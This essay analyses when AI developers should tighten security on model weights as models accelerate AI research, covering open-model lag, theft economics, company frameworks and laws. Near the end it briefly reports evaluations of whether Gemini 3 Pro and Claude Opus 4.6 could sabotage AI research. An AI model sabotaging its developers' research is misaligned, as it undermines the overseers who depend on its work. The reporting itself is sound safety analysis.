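A rival can also wait until someone publishes a similar model and then download it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months.

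The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated attack through a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models had been catching up. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

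More recent estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 result that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking, and a September result that puts open models about seven months behind on visual reasoning about furniture assembly. These tests differ from the earlier ones, so they don't show that the gap has grown.

There is much less evidence about AI research itself. The closest comes from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks on which an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. DeepSeek's R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, but it did not fully catch up. Those comparisons are now old. By August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming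 and longer tasks people had been paying Anthropic for. Open models therefore probably now give some research uplift, though perhaps less than the best closed ones.

### What a lag of four months is worth

If an equally useful open model arrives four months after a closed one, stealing the closed model brings the uplift forward by four months at most. When the whole uplift transfers, the thief's extra progress is

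extra progress = (speed-up − 1) × lag

where the speed-up is how many times faster the model makes the thief's research, and progress is in months at the thief's old pace.

| Speed-up from the model | Extra progress with a 4-month lag | With an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1 month | 2 months |
| 2 times | 4 months | 8 months |
| 3 times | 8 months | 16 months |
| 10 times | 36 months | 72 months |

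If the model doubles the speed of research, preventing the theft denies the rival four months of progress, compared with 12 in the example without open models. If it speeds up research by only a quarter, preventing the theft denies the rival about a month. But a four-month lag matters far more if the model makes research ten times as fast. A short lag therefore weakens the case for strict security more for an early research assistant than for a model that does most of the research.

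The four-month figure may be too low for this purpose because it is measured from a closed model's release. The developer may have used the model in-house for months before that, and a thief could have stolen it then.

The figure also measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's level, which can differ from how long open developers will need to reach the level of today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index: GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. Epoch AI likewise found an average gap of 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. AISI also said that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos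 Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026.

Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. If Epoch's index has the same problem, the real lag could be nearly eight months. The paper's estimate of the gap may be too high, however, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, some of which may run them badly. AISI thinks that its own tests slightly underestimate open models, since it did not try hard to get the best performance from them.

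How far open models lag behind closed ones may also depend on distillation. The White House has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. If open models keep up partly by learning from closed ones, better defences against distillation would lengthen the lag and make weight security more valuable. Developers could also stop publishing their best models, as Alibaba has recently shown signs of doing.

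For some rivals, waiting for an open-weight model means building it themselves. Chinese laboratories make many of the best open-weight models, so when Z.ai is four months behind, that lag is how long its own work takes, and theft would let it skip those months. A laboratory elsewhere gets the open model without having done the work, so publication removes more of its reason to steal.

### What is left for weight security to protect

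How much a theft adds depends mostly on how widely the developer shares the model.

| Who can use the model | What a rival can get without stealing the weights | What theft still adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights public | The model itself | Nothing |
| Any paying customer | Research help and answers for distillation | Large-scale use, retraining and freedom from monitoring |
| Selected customers | A little access through resellers or partners, and later an open model | Most of the uplift until a similar model is available |
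| Only the developer's staff | Methods, if spies or former employees pass them on | Nearly all of the uplift, possibly for many months |

An open-weight model makes weight security redundant only if it is just as useful for research. A model with the same score on a general index may still be less useful, so a developer would have to compare the open model with its own on research tasks before relying on an exception like Google's for similar public models.

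Weight security is nearly redundant against an American laboratory that mainly wants help with programming, because the laboratory can buy that help legally and is rarely far behind the leader anyway. A Chinese laboratory has to buy access through resellers, and Anthropic may close the accounts or read what it sends. It also has fewer chips, so distillation may save it a good deal of compute, but stealing the weights would still give it a better model than distillation would, and the freedom to retrain it.

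Stolen methods make weight security redundant only if a rival has a steady source inside the company and enough compute to use what it learns. A developer that suspects a rival has these should protect its methods as well as its weights, because the same employee might be able to steal both.

Weight security protects the most uplift when a developer keeps a strong research model to itself. Suppose a model doubles the pace of research, and its developer uses it internally for six months before selling access. An equally good open model comes out four months after that. If the whole uplift transfers, a rival that can't buy access gains ten extra months of progress by stealing the model at the start, compared with four by stealing it on the day sales begin.

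## Weighing the cost of security and the need for others to adopt it

Strong security takes money, staff and time away from the research it protects, and a thief who fails at one laboratory can try another. A developer can therefore spend heavily on security, and a rival can still get an equally good model elsewhere.

### What strong security costs

Staff numbers give a rough idea of the expense. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 protections to require 5 to 10% of employees. At a laboratory with 3,000 employees, that would be 150 to 300 people working on security, and ASL-3 didn't even cover states that target the company.

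Security also slows experiments. A limit on outgoing data delays both thieves and researchers who need to move a model to another data centre. Anyone who wants access to the weights has to wait for a colleague's approval. At SL5, a laboratory might have to give up training one model across several sites.

Many employees would lose access to the weights altogether. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) limits access to the weights of the company's most capable models mainly to core research, safety and security teams. For models that pose a critical risk, Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations that log what people do, and physical limits on how fast data can travel between the weights and the outside world.

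Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, goes further. It says that the strict access limits needed for Meta's most dangerous models are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development requires a broader team to work with the model. This may be too pessimistic if someone builds better software that lets most researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

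Security also makes outside scrutiny harder. Microsoft lets outside experts evaluate its models only if they meet its security standards. Sometimes it gives them access to the model, and sometimes they only review tests that its own staff have run. Experts who only review tests can find mistakes in them but may never discover what the tests left out.

Google repeatedly cites "innovation costs" to explain why it doesn't recommend more security, but neither Google nor Meta estimates how much slower research would become. A simple calculation suggests how much slowing might be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a leader with a research model makes 24 months of progress in a year, and a thief who gets the whole uplift at the start of the year gains 12 months. Suppose, for illustration, that strong security cuts the chance of such a theft from 20% to 2%. The leader then avoids an expected loss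 of 18% of 12 months, or about 2.2 months of its lead. A 9% slowdown in its own research would cancel out this benefit. If the theft is worth only 6 months, because the rival would soon have built a similar model itself, a 4.5% slowdown would do so.

This calculation covers only the leader's position relative to its rival. A slower leader may partly benefit everyone else, since one reason to secure the weights is to give society more time to adapt. But the same controls slow safety research and delay whatever good the next model would do.

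### Whether one careful laboratory achieves anything

Google believes its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire field applies them, and will otherwise be "of limited social utility". Google makes this claim about its misuse thresholds and extends it to AI research in a footnote. It also calls the safety and security of leading models a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits no matter who pays.

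Imagine three laboratories with equally capable models, each with a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

where each p is one laboratory's chance of a theft. With all three at 20%, this comes to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The table shows what happens as the laboratories improve their security one after another.

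| Laboratories that cut their risk to 2% | Chance that someone steals at least one model | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | |
| One | 37% | 12 points |
| Two | 23% | 14 points |
| All three | 6% | 17 points |

The first laboratory to act cuts its own risk by nine tenths but the overall risk by only about a quarter. The last to act reduces the overall risk by more for the same expense, because its model is by then the only easy one left to steal. Each laboratory therefore has more reason to act if it expects the others to act too, which supports Google's call for joint action. But even if no others follow, cutting the overall risk by about a quarter has some value.

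The first laboratory may achieve less than this if the attackers it shuts out turn to the other two. If that raises their risk from 20% to 25% each, the overall chance is 45%, barely lower than before. The thefts might also not be independent. For example, a single flaw in equipment from a shared supplier could expose all three laboratories. In the extreme case where a thief can rob either all of them or none, the overall chance is 20%, and it stays there if only one laboratory fixes the flaw.

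The result is very different when one laboratory is well ahead. If only the leader's model gives much research uplift, the leader can cut the chance of a thief getting that uplift from 20% to 2% by improving its own security. Weak security at the other laboratories adds little to this risk, because their models would give a thief much less help.

A lead may not last all year. Suppose the other two laboratories reach the leader's present level after six months, and their risk of theft stays at 20% a year. The chance that someone steals a model of at least this level during the year is 36% if nobody improves security, and 22% if only the leader does. The difference between these figures understates the benefit, because the leader's security prevents the early thefts, which give a thief the longest head start.

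Google's statement is therefore reasonable for laboratories that are level with each other but too strong for a clear leader. AI Futures Project estimated that the leading American companies were only zero to two months apart, which is closer to the case of three equals. But such estimates rely mostly on models that people outside the company can test. A laboratory that keeps a strong research model for its own staff may be further ahead than outsiders can tell.

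Google emphasizes joint action most at SL4, which it recommends for a model that can fully automate a research team's work. This seems the wrong level at which to emphasize it. The first laboratory to build such a model will, for a while, be the only one that has it. Even if its rivals are just two months behind, it could make far more progress in those two months than it could have in the same time earlier. If the leader waits for the others to adopt SL4 first, it leaves the most valuable model without that protection when the leader's own security matters most.

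A leading laboratory also has a selfish reason to pay for security, because it would lose its lead if its weights were stolen. Evenly matched laboratories have much less to lose to each other, so they most need an agreement or a law to make them act. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to separate its own commitments from its recommendations to the industry reflects the same difficulty of getting laboratories to act without one.

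### Which other developers have a research threshold

Several other developers have published policies like those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but few of those policies link AI research to a clear standard of weight security. The table draws on Microsoft's and Meta's policies, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) and the excerpts from Nvidia's policy that METR published in December 2025.

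| Developer | Trigger related to AI research | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | High: several days of general work, or most coding tasks at expert level, without help. Critical: full automation of AI research at a fraction of the labour cost | High: against most cybercrime groups and insiders. Critical: the company's highest level, still in development |
| Meta | Work of a senior research engineer without help, or AI progress well above historical rates | Tighter control of access to the weights |
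| Amazon | Full automation of the research, development and deployment of models that pose severe risks | Measures against unauthorized access, with no attacker class given |
| xAI | None among its four main areas of risk | General measures, whatever the model's research ability |
| Nvidia | None | Access for essential staff only, at first, for any model with leading abilities |

Microsoft's approach is the closest to Google's. Microsoft's High level would usually begin well before full automation, and it requires protection similar to SL3. The company also uses RAND's scale as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights. But the High threshold measures how much a model can do alone, so a model that makes researchers much faster but needs constant direction could stay below it. Microsoft also considers what people can already do with other tools, including open-weight models, so the spread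 of similar models could lower its rating of a new one.

Meta instead worries that AI research ability could speed up development so much that new abilities appear faster than its staff can evaluate them. This is a good reason to slow down or test more, but securing the weights would not help its staff keep up. Meta separately says that strong weight security is important while it develops a model that could enable a catastrophe.

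Meta's wording is oddly weaker where the risk is greater. At its critical level, it promises to prevent theft only as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a condition it doesn't attach at its high level. Presumably it is admitting that it might not be able to stop the most capable attackers, but "commercially practicable" also lets it decide that a protection costs too much.

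Amazon's threshold covers only full automation of AI research, so a model that doubles the pace of its researchers would not trigger it. Amazon says it won't publicly deploy a model that passes a critical threshold without appropriate safeguards, but that commitment by itself doesn't prevent theft before release. Amazon already protects its models with encryption, hardware security keys and isolated networks, so the threshold may matter less than the company's everyday security.

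xAI lists weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as its main areas of risk. It encrypts weights, restricts access by job and bases its controls on NIST 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. It promises to maintain a written goal that names the attackers it wants to stop, including states. It also defends against distillation of its models' reasoning, which it considers a cheap and highly effective way to copy advanced abilities. These measures could protect a model with research uplift quite well, but xAI has not promised to strengthen them when a model reaches a given level of research ability.

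Company size doesn't explain the differences. Magic, a small company that builds AI programming models, promised stronger weight security once its models could dramatically speed up AI progress or replace high-level researchers, according to the same METR comparison. It aimed first to make theft extremely difficult for groups without state backing, and eventually for states too.

There is much less to report about Mistral and the leading Chinese developers. None of them was among the twelve companies whose policies METR compared. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and ranked Mistral last. These grades are for safety overall, so they don't show how well each company protects its weights.

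Some Chinese institutions study severe risks systematically. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), written for the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, assesses the dangers of advanced models. But this research doesn't commit DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI to anything. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models, so a promise to secure weights would be useful only if it also covered the decision to publish.

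Joint adoption is therefore a long way off. Even the companies that have a threshold for AI research capability have set it at very different levels, and most of them do not promise to stop any particular class of attacker once a model crosses it.

### What the laws require

Laws could solve part of this problem by putting the same duty on every developer. The rules in Europe and California cover weight security, but neither sets a specific standard for models that provide research uplift.

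Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to securing their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life, well enough to keep the risks from theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release acceptable. The code connects this commitment to AI research only indirectly. The risks that companies must assess include loss of control, which can arise from a model that improves itself or creates other models. Companies must also define measurable levels for each risk, based on what their models can do. A company could use these rules to justify a threshold for AI research capabilities with a matching security level, but it could also conclude that its ordinary security is adequate.

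California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for their leading models. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer or modification by insiders and outsiders. This requirement applies whatever the model's research ability, and the developer chooses how strong the protection will be. But because developers must follow their own frameworks, a research threshold that a company includes is no longer a purely voluntary promise. Any exceptions in the framework also apply, so a company that words its framework vaguely takes on much less of a duty than one that words it precisely.

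Companies may have a reason to promise less. A company that sets a firm security level for research uplift could break the law by missing it, while a competitor that only describes its current practices runs little risk. A law that set a common minimum would remove the advantage of promising less.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also influencing company policies. Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026 to follow the European code and the laws of California and New York. It now checks any model the relevant laws cover for early signs of dangerous abilities. So the laws can widen the range of models a company tests, even where the company still sets its own research threshold.

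At the federal level, the Great American AI Act was a discussion draft in June 2026. That month, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the most important requirements of a proposed federal framework relied on methods that did not exist yet. These included ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. A regulator could not enforce a legal research threshold without an agreed way to tell whether a model has crossed it. A simpler law could require a minimum level of security for all leading models, though the minimum would be too strict for some models or too weak for others.

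### Who gains power when weights stay secure

Weight security keeps a model under the control of the company that built it. In the earlier example, the leader goes from 6 months ahead to 18 months ahead within a year if nobody steals its research model. If the leader also lets only its own staff use the model, it gains a growing advantage over everyone else, possibly including the governments that are supposed to regulate the company. Since SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies, one state could end up sharing this advantage.

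However, theft is a poor way to spread power. The thief best able to use the model would be a large, state-backed laboratory, so the likely result is two very powerful organizations instead of one. A public leak would reach many more people, but those with large data centres would still gain the most. A developer that wants to share the benefits can sell access to the model without giving anyone the weights.

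This reply works well for a model on sale, but much less well for one that the developer keeps in-house, which is the case in which weight security protects the most uplift. Securing that model is still better than letting a state steal it, but someone outside the company needs to know that it exists and how the company uses it. Meta plans to assess the risks of its internal use regularly and give authorities a summary "as appropriate". Google aims to inform governments if a model crosses one of its thresholds and poses a material public safety risk that Google hasn't dealt with. Each company decides for itself when to report, so neither plan offers much protection against a company that prefers to keep its advantage secret.

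### Whether secrecy weakens oversight

Strict security can also make it easier for a company to hide mistakes. If fewer employees can work with a model, fewer will notice dangerous behaviour or report it. A company can also cite security to refuse an outside researcher access when its real concern is embarrassment.

But a company can keep its weights secret and still publish its test results, describe its safeguards and let outside experts question the model freely. Experts who need to study the model's internal workings could do so on the company's machines. Meta, for example, promises to report its test methods, results and approach to weight security with each major release, although it may redact trade secrets.

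The conflict gets worse if a developer also tries to protect its algorithmic secrets, because then it has to control what people know as well as what they can copy. It can stop an auditor from copying the weights, but not from remembering how the training works. This is a reason to keep a weight-security requirement narrow and to include outside testing in it, so that a company can't comply simply by shutting everyone out.

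### Whether a secure lead speeds up a race

Securing weights may encourage racing. A company that expects to keep what it builds has more reason to invest in building faster. A rival that can't steal the leader's model may spend more on its own research and cut corners on safety to catch up. A government that fears permanent defeat could even try to sabotage the leader's data centres.

The opposing claim is that a secure lead gives a developer time for safety work. A developer with a rival just behind it can't stop to investigate a problem without being overtaken, while one with a long lead can. The earlier example illustrates the difference a theft makes. It assumes that the theft happens at the start of the year and transfers the whole uplift. At the end of the year, the leader stops to work on safety, and its rival continues.

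| Case | Leader's lead after a year | Rival's pace from then on | How long the leader can stop before the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival steals the model | 6 months | 2 times | 3 months |
| The rival builds a similar model after six months | 12 months | 2 times | 6 months |
| The rival never gets a similar model | 18 months | 1 time | 18 months |

The theft halves the time available even if the rival would soon have built a similar model, and leaves much less time otherwise. A stolen model can therefore speed up a race at least as much as a secure one, because it narrows the gap between two laboratories and makes both faster.

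But a lead only provides more time if the leader uses it to slow down, and recent policies give little assurance of that. Microsoft still promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. Meta used to call for a stop at its critical level, but since April 2026 it has allowed development to continue with sufficient safeguards. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead, though this suggests that a lead would make a pause more likely.

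The leader's domestic competitors are a bigger problem. Good security might preserve a lead of about seven months over Chinese laboratories, but if an American company stops for three months, another could overtake it within two, so no company could safely use all of that lead alone. The claim that security provides time is therefore much stronger if the leading companies agree to slow down together, or if a government requires them to. Otherwise, they may spend most of the time competing with each other.

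### What open release would offer instead

The duty to secure weights also conflicts with the benefits of publishing them. Meta argues that openness lets outsiders inspect a model, which can improve risk assessment and give people better reasons to trust the model. Universities and small companies can adapt an open model to their needs without depending on a few large suppliers, and customers don't have to send private data to the developer.

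A developer can provide some of these benefits, but not all, without publishing the weights. It can give researchers free or deeper access, but it can also withdraw that access or change the model. The strongest reply is that publication is irreversible, while a developer that keeps the weights secure can still publish them later, once it decides the model is safe enough.

Even Meta accepts limits on openness. It won't deploy a model above its moderate risk level until safeguards reduce the risk to that level. When it plans to publish the weights, it tests the model on the assumption that attackers will train it further. A model might pass such a test for weapons if its developer had removed the relevant knowledge. Research uplift is harder to remove because it comes largely from programming and reasoning skills, which also make the model useful to everyone else.

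Security and openness conflict less if the developer keeps the weights secret only temporarily. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months, so a developer could protect a new research model strictly while it is ahead and publish the weights once other models offer similar help. Universities and small companies would wait some months for the model, and rivals would be denied the head start that made it worth stealing. This works only while each new model is a modest improvement. If a model made research ten times as fast, its developer would make years of ordinary progress during a few months of secrecy, and the weights might no longer help anyone catch up by the time they were published.

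## Deciding when the duty begins and whether it adds anything

A developer that has promised to guard a model more closely once it speeds up research has to find out whether the model is doing so. The developer can give the model research tasks and score the results, or check whether its own research has sped up. Tests can be run early but cover only a small part of a researcher's work. An actual speed-up is better evidence, but staff may have been using the model for months before anyone can measure it.

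### Testing the model or measuring the laboratory

For its Gemini 3 models, Google relied mainly on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google left out two tasks that need internet access and gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five. For four of these five tasks, only the best attempt counted, and matching a solution written by a person earned a score of 1.

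Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04. Its successor reached 1.27 in February 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). On one task the newer model cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google judged both models to be below its alert threshold, but the newer model's card doesn't give the score that would reach that threshold, so an outsider can't tell how close 1.27 is.

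Google uses RE-Bench to rule out uplift. The benchmark's tasks cover a narrow part of AI research, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to speed up the field as a whole, though a model that does well may still be poor at other research tasks. This reasoning only works when scores are low. A model has now scored above the human solution, and that is hard to call low even if taking the best of 16 attempts inflates the score. The benchmark is therefore weaker evidence against uplift than it was.

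Google also judged acceleration indirectly. Gemini 3 Pro was below the warning level for automating research, so Google DeepMind inferred that the model couldn't yet speed up AI progress substantially. But it acknowledges in the same report that the two abilities are likely to appear together but might not. For example, a model might save every researcher two hours a day without ever being able to finish a long task unaided.

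Google also allows itself to use evidence of its own progress, which is closer to what its threshold describes. But it is hard to tell how much of that progress the model caused. A laboratory that doubles its chips or hires better researchers will also progress faster, so it has to estimate how fast it would have moved without the model. Outsiders can hardly check this estimate because they don't see the experiments.

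In October 2026, Google added a broader assessment for Gemini 4 Argon of how far AI has automated research inside the company. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI has not significantly sped up AI research from end to end, but is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, thinks Google is still well short of its alert thresholds for research and estimates about a 31% chance that a crossing will be reported before the end of 2027.

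A broad assessment can use far more evidence than a benchmark, but the company decides how to interpret it. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, sees the same trend at the other large laboratories and argues that it works only where a company has a strong safety culture. In thezvi's view, the laboratories' decisions have been reasonable so far, but none of them is willing to commit to anything.

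### Why "has been used" comes late

Suppose a laboratory finishes training a research model in January. Its staff need until April to build the model into their daily work. Their better ideas go into a new model, which finishes training in October, and the laboratory can start to see whether its models are improving faster only then. If the duty begins once the model "has been used" to speed up progress, it begins near the end of the year. A thief could have taken the weights in January. If the model doubled the thief's pace of research, the thief could gain up to 12 extra months of progress before the duty started.

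The delay could be somewhat shorter, because a laboratory can measure many improvements in small experiments without waiting for a large training run. But some delay is unavoidable if the trigger depends on results the model has already produced.

Google's alert thresholds only partly solve this. They guard against a surprise between two regular tests, but they don't guarantee the security team any particular amount of time to prepare, and the strongest protections take years to build. Google also says it may choose the specific protections only when a model reaches a threshold, based on the threats at that point. That makes sense for software settings, but much less sense for special chips or a redesigned data centre.

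Another gap concerns models that stay in-house. Google checks versions of a model during development, but the only fixed deadline for its full assessment is the first release outside the company. A model that staff use for six months before release could give them uplift throughout that time.

A rough calculation shows how early a useful warning would have to come. Suppose the duty should be in force when a model makes researchers four times as productive, which under the formula with the two square roots doubles the pace of progress. If productivity grows at a steady rate, then

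alert level = 4 ÷ 2^(months needed for security ÷ months per doubling)

| Time needed to build the security | Alert level if productivity doubles every 6 months | If it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.8 times | 3.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | No uplift yet | 2 times |
| 24 months | No uplift yet | No uplift yet |

If securing the weights takes two years, the developer has to start before the model gives any uplift, even if uplift grows at the slower rate. Real uplift won't grow this neatly, but no test of current models can give a warning that far ahead. The developer therefore has to rely on forecasts to decide when to start the slowest measures, and can wait for a test result only before starting the quicker ones. Thiergart and colleagues' plan for SL5 fits this approach well, because switching on the prepared defences should take no more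 than six months, and a developer could plausibly get that much warning by measuring its researchers' productivity.

Anthropic's early experience shows how hard it is to set a margin in advance. The first version of its policy called for tests with a buffer for sixfold scaling, so that they would give warning well before a larger model became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. It had used observation and rough predictions instead. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That probably made each test better, but if productivity doubles every six months, a model's usefulness could double between tests.

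Better measurements of everyday research might give more warning than benchmarks do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates, and propose metrics for the extent of automation and its effects on progress and oversight. They also ask whether automation speeds up new capabilities more than safety work, and whether people can still supervise research as it accelerates. For weight security, the useful early signs would be those that change before overall progress does, such as the length of the tasks staff can hand over to AI and how often they have to step in.

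### What Anthropic means by doubling

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy described its research threshold as AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, from April 2026, that it meant overall progress.

Anthropic said that the clarification didn't significantly change the policy's substance, but it changes the trigger a lot for anyone who had read the threshold the other way. Under the formula with the two square roots, researchers who are twice as productive make only 41% more progress. To double progress, they have to be four times as productive, or about 3.2 times even with Whitfill and Wu's most favourable estimate of how easily labour replaces compute.

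Overall progress is a sensible measure of how quickly society has to adapt, but researcher productivity seems better for deciding how well to guard the weights. If a laboratory is very short of chips, its model might make researchers four times as productive but barely speed up overall progress, because the laboratory spends most of its time waiting for experiments. A thief with more chips could gain much more from the same model. The laboratory would then be below a threshold for overall progress even though its weights were well worth stealing.

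A productivity trigger would also come earlier, since staff notice that they are working faster before the effect appears in a new model. But it would be easier to get wrong, because staff estimates of their speed-up vary widely and are probably too high.

### What the developers have found

The companies themselves made all of the judgements below.

| Model | Date | Who judged | Conclusion about AI research |
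|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Google | Substantially below the alert threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Anthropic | Does not reach AI R&D-4, but this is getting harder to rule out |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Google | Below the alert threshold |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Google | No significant end-to-end acceleration, with some parts of the work automated |

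Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 was the least comfortable. Anthropic said that ruling out AI R&D-4, its threshold for a model that could replace a junior remote researcher, required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had given the same warning about Opus 4.5. Rather than rely on its judgement alone, it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work.

If Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it labels the model accordingly and applies protections. Google states this rule for its thresholds in general. The rule is clear for weapons and hacking, but it is hard to apply to a threshold that requires a speed-up to have happened already. A developer can reasonably say that it can't rule out that a model might help a terrorist, but it would sound odd saying that it can't rule out having sped up its own research, even though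 this may well be true with the measurements available.

The developers' accounts of their research sound more dramatic than their verdicts on the thresholds. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Even if the 26% took no human time and everything else went at its old speed, researchers would be 1.35 times as productive, and with the two square roots, progress would be only 16% faster.

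On the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead half of the work to double productivity and three quarters to double progress. If its share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would pass half in about February 2027 and three quarters in about August 2027. Anthropic's clarification would delay the trigger by six months. The calculation leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead, so the threshold could be reached sooner, but a shortage of chips could delay it.

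OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still direct the work. A system meets OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A system that reliably finishes several days of skilled work might help a research team more than the title "intern" implies. Whether it reaches High depends on how often it fails, how much checking it needs and how many copies OpenAI can run.

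There is little independent evidence of how much models speed up AI research. Outside testers examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research, and Google DeepMind reports that it was better at this than earlier Gemini models but failed to carry out complex sabotage consistently. These results are only weak evidence of how much the model speeds up honest work. AI Futures Project used surveys of Anthropic's staff and concluded that research as a whole had sped up much less than coding.

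Experts also draw different conclusions from the same facts. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automated AI research, describes some observers who see the growing use of AI in laboratories as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software. A figure such as Anthropic's 26% is unlikely to settle the disagreement, because people who disagree about the remaining 74% can each cite the figure as support.

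### Whether the trigger has changed anything

Other risks have usually triggered stronger security before AI research uplift did. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced ASL-3 security over the risk that a model could help people make weapons. It released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 together that month, and applied the ASL-3 standard to Opus 4 but only ASL-2 to Sonnet 4. The weapons threshold therefore changed how the company treated a model. The lower research threshold also called for ASL-3 security, so it could add nothing for later models that already had it.

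Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of a threshold that would have added little. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have created only one new duty, to write a case about misalignment. Anthropic had also promised a sabotage report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it did most of what the threshold required even though it concluded that the model hadn't crossed it.

At OpenAI, a High rating for AI self-improvement requires the same security standard the company has applied since July 2025, when it first treated a model as High in biology. A High self-improvement rating for GPT-6 Astra would therefore not by itself strengthen the protection of its weights. Hacking ability has also reached the top level, Critical, ahead of research ability, since OpenAI named Astra its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

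| Developer | Security called for by other dangers | What research uplift would add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High standard since July 2025, because of biology | Nothing at High |
| Anthropic, under version 2.2 | ASL-3 since May 2025, because of weapons | Nothing at AI R&D-4, but at least ASL-4 at AI R&D-5 |
| Google | SL2+ for weapons, hacking or manipulation | SL3, or SL4 for full automation |
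| xAI | The same general measures whatever a model's research ability | Nothing, since xAI has no research threshold |

Google is the exception, because it recommends more security for its research levels than for any of its other levels. According to the summary that thezvi quotes, Google can't rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching Google's thresholds for weapons and hacking. Google would recommend only SL2+ if Argon reached those thresholds, but SL3 if it found that Argon had substantially sped up research. The practical change might still be small, because SL2+ is already close to SL3.

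xAI has no threshold for AI research ability, so it has little reason to test for that ability. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the tests for dangerous dual-use abilities cover weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

No developer appears to have publicly strengthened its weight security because of research uplift alone. A company may have done so privately, and each has commercial reasons to protect a model that cost so much to train. But the published decisions were based on other dangers, mostly because developers found signs of those dangers first.

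That order could change if a laboratory removed biological knowledge from a model's training data, or built a model purely for programming and kept it in-house. Such a model might never come near a weapons threshold and still help a thief a great deal with research.

A weapons finding may also not last. Google DeepMind at first couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its weapons threshold, then concluded that it hadn't. After Google revised its framework, the newer Gemini 3 Pro didn't even reach the alert threshold for weapons. If a developer requires strong security only because of such a finding, a change in the test or the definition could remove that requirement, however useful the model is for AI research.

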